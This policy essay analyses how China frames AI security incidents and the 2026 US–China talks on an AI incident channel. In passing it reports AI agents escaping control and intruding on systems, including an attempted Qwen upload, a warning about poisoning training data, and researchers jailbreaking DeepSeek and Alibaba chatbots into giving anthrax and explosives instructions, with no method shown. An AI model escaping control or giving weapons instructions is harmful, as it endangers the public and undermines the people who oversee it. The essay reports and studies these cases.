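The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, has a popular account on the messaging app WeChat where it warns the public about spies. It described one case in which an employee used an open-source AI tool on internal files. The tool left the computer open to the internet without a password, and someone using a foreign IP address downloaded sensitive material. An IT department could have described the same event as carelessness. The foreign address was weak evidence of who took the files, because hackers routinely send their traffic through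 other countries.

The ministry sometimes makes much more specific accusations and names the party it accuses. In October 2025 it accused the American NSA of hacking the centre that keeps China's standard time, though AI was not the main subject of that case.

| Incident | Who took charge | Party blamed | What officials wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi crash | Local police, then the industry ministry | Carmakers that exaggerated | Testing and plainer advertising |
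| Zhuzhou robotaxi | Local authorities | Nobody at first | Nothing announced at first |
| Earthquake picture | Local police | The user who spread it | Punishment of the user |
| Downloaded office files | Ministry of State Security | A careless employee and someone abroad | Safer use of AI tools |
| Time centre | Ministry of State Security | The NSA | Protection from American hacking |

A foreign connection seems to determine whether an incident is treated as a national-security threat, as the hospital example suggests. But the table partly reflects the ministry's job, which is to find foreign spies, so many of the cases on its WeChat account involve foreigners. The ministry has also published advice that applies to any attacker, such as an August 2025 warning that a small amount of false text could corrupt a model's training. It would be better to compare two similar leaks, one to a foreign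 address and one to a Chinese address, but leaks to Chinese addresses are rarely publicized.

Political security also affects which failures regulators look for. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. A later standard lists 31 risks that developers must test for, starting with violations of those values. If a chatbot criticises the Party, its developer has a security problem even though nobody is hurt and no foreigner is involved. An American developer would not have to report the same output as an incident.

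### How Beijing answers accusations

Chinese officials respond differently when others report the incident. They denied involvement in GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state group. When American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, the Chinese embassy treated the accusation as an attack on China's AI development. This is also a rival-threat framing, with the United States as the rival and its accusation as the harmful act.

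On 13 November 2026 foreign minister Wang Yi told American visitors in Beijing that the two countries should cooperate more on AI and oppose the overuse of security and politics as reasons for restrictions, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). The objection is familiar from securitization theory, but it is odd coming from a government that lists 20 kinds of security and has restricted products itself. In May 2023 China's internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American chipmaker, after a security review whose evidence it did not publish. The American order against DeepSeek three years later was rather similar.

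Wang's complaint still has some force, because listing many security fields at home is different from stopping another country's companies from buying chips. But it would be stronger if Beijing objected to the practice in general, not only when Chinese companies lose business.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, responded to the American control incidents with a proposal for sharing information. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article carried by Wallstreetcn, it proposed that the Chinese and American governments both be told immediately when a model escapes or gets out of control. It wanted them to agree on which incidents to report, how fast, what information to share and what should happen when someone fails to report. It argued that without records of past cases, nobody would understand how the risks were changing.

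The Qwen test is harder to fit into this approach because the model under suspicion was Chinese. To report the test properly, Alibaba would have to open its training records to outsiders, possibly including American officials who suspect the company of spying.

### The incident channel

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in New York in September 2026, during their eighth round of trade talks. The report reprinted in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) used standard diplomatic language, "candid, in-depth and constructive". Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* says Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the talks as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade mechanism.

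Economic officials therefore run the talks on both sides, even though Trump put his intelligence chief in charge of AI incidents at home in October. This may be because Bessent and He already met regularly and could include an AI agreement in the same package as tariffs. But a quarrel over trade could also interrupt the talks about runaway agents.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's account of what the leaders agreed. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The next exchange would take place "by November 2026". The Chinese account describes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", an exchange "in November 2026" and a channel for "AI incidents".

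The substance is nearly identical. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House also claimed both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". Before the summit, Trump had said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

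Neither text defines an incident. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026) points out that the White House document also leaves open who will run the channel and how. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an incident would be a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The definition would affect how the channel is used, because a government calling about a stolen model would be making an accusation, but it might be asking for help if it called about a market crash.

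Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested some thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent getting unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and said anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders.

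The threshold would determine whether the channel gets used. Chan's threshold would exclude almost every control incident of 2026, including the Hugging Face intrusion, because the damage was small. Triolo's would include such an intrusion if the victim were in the other country. Neither would clearly cover the Qwen upload, which failed. A low threshold would give officials practice before a disaster, but it would also require them to tell a rival about embarrassing failures, possibly every month.

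Triolo also noted that each government must first hear about incidents from its own companies. China seems better prepared for this on paper. Since November 2025, its rules have required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within one hour, and most other network operators to do so within four hours. The American guidance on control incidents, by contrast, is voluntary. But a Chinese local government that wants to protect a robotaxi company may be reluctant to share bad news with Beijing, and even more reluctant to share it with Washington.

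Bessent said in November that the channel would let each side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, and that he expected to exchange ideas on testing models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet). When the leaders met again in Shenzhen later that month, on 19 November, Xi again called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. Trump also urged caution about the technology but rejected what he called "globalist" regulation, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

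The two governments then described the result differently. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in any military decision. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither side had explained how this would work or be verified. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* observes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems. Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into a more specific promise, or Beijing may have preferred not to publish one.

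*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news group UDN, reported that the next China–US AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. Neither government appears to have announced a result. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December, according to Ng's (2026) *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### A subject that neither side had to defend

Before the September summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48. Neither subject requires a government to answer for its own conduct. Opening with distillation would have made Chinese officials defend their companies, and opening with chip controls would have made the Americans defend their policy.

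The earlier talks give this explanation some support. American and Chinese officials held a formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and they announced no agreement. In November of that year, Joe Biden and Xi did agree that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government was accusing the other of giving that decision to a machine. The two governments apparently find it easier to agree about a danger when neither is suspected of causing it, and runaway agents are a new danger of this kind.

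But the agents can't be the whole explanation. Trump and Xi both wanted a calm relationship in 2026, and Trump reportedly delayed blacklisting DeepSeek and other Chinese companies to preserve it. AI had also become much more capable since the Geneva meeting. In The Straits Times, Chan suggested that Trump also felt freer to approve talks because he believed the United States was ahead in AI. If so, an American president who thought China was catching up might refuse to talk about the same incidents.

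The subject was also more comfortable for China. American companies had made nearly all the agents known to have escaped, so Beijing could discuss them without admitting anything. But if a Chinese company's agent broke into an American bank, Chinese officials would have to report the failure to a government that already suspects Chinese companies of theft, and some in Washington would probably treat the report as a cover story.

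According to Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, the central difficulty is how either country would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway" if agents got into sensitive infrastructure. A phone call can't prove that, because a state that had attacked on purpose could also call and blame a runaway agent. To be believed, the caller would need to share logs and stop the agent where the other side could see it, and perhaps accept help.

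The American definition of a control incident would be awkward for a hotline, because a hotline is most useful before anyone has ruled out an adversary. The two governments would do better to define a reportable incident by what has happened, such as an agent operating on foreign servers without permission, and determine the cause later.

### Two readings of Beijing's safety language

Some foreign scientists see China as the partner the world needs. An opinion article in *Nature* urged other governments to engage with China's AI rules and join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing has proposed. These scientists can cite the framework's warnings about loss of control and Yuyuan Tantian's call for consequences when someone fails to report an incident. On reporting, at least, that call goes further than anything Trump has offered publicly.

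China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* argues instead that China's leaders see AI first as a way to raise the country's standing. It notes that the government's 2017 AI plan put international status ahead of security and economic growth. It predicts that the proposed organisation will promote Chinese products and a model of government that puts the state before individual rights. The project's researchers also got a DeepSeek model and an Alibaba chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax and explosives, using a roughly three-year-old trick that took about five minutes.

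Critics ran these tests informally, and another team might get different results. But the results fit NIST's finding that DeepSeek's models complied with most malicious requests, and the doctrine offers a partial explanation. Developers who answer to regulators for political content will work hardest on political content. Weak protection against weapons advice is therefore consistent with a government that cares a great deal about *anquan* but means something different by it than a biosecurity expert would. It doesn't show that Xi is insincere about keeping AI under control.

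The Zhuzhou crash also counts against the hopeful reading. China Media Project argues that local governments have a long record of ignoring safety when Beijing wants growth, and the central government wants AI to reach 70 percent of society and the economy within two years. China said little about a robotaxi accident on its own streets, so it may be slow to tell other countries about a more serious failure.

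Both readings could be right, because a government that uses AI rules to censor its citizens also has reasons to keep a rogue agent out of its power stations. The United States can exchange warnings about such agents without trusting China's motives, just as it could trade information about nuclear accidents with the Soviet Union. But it needs to be careful about what comes with the offer, because Wang Yi presented cooperation on AI alongside his objection to security restrictions. Washington had no intention of giving up its chip controls, which it tightened three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

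The sceptics' argument is strongest against the World AI Cooperation Organization, where Beijing would gain influence by helping to write rules for other countries. It is much weaker against a narrow incident channel, which gives China little influence and would expose China's own failures if it worked. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri wants the two governments to go on to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump would then have to consider the kind of rule he rejected in Shenzhen, and Beijing would have to decide whether a Chinese model that explains how to make anthrax is as serious a security failure as one that criticises the Party.
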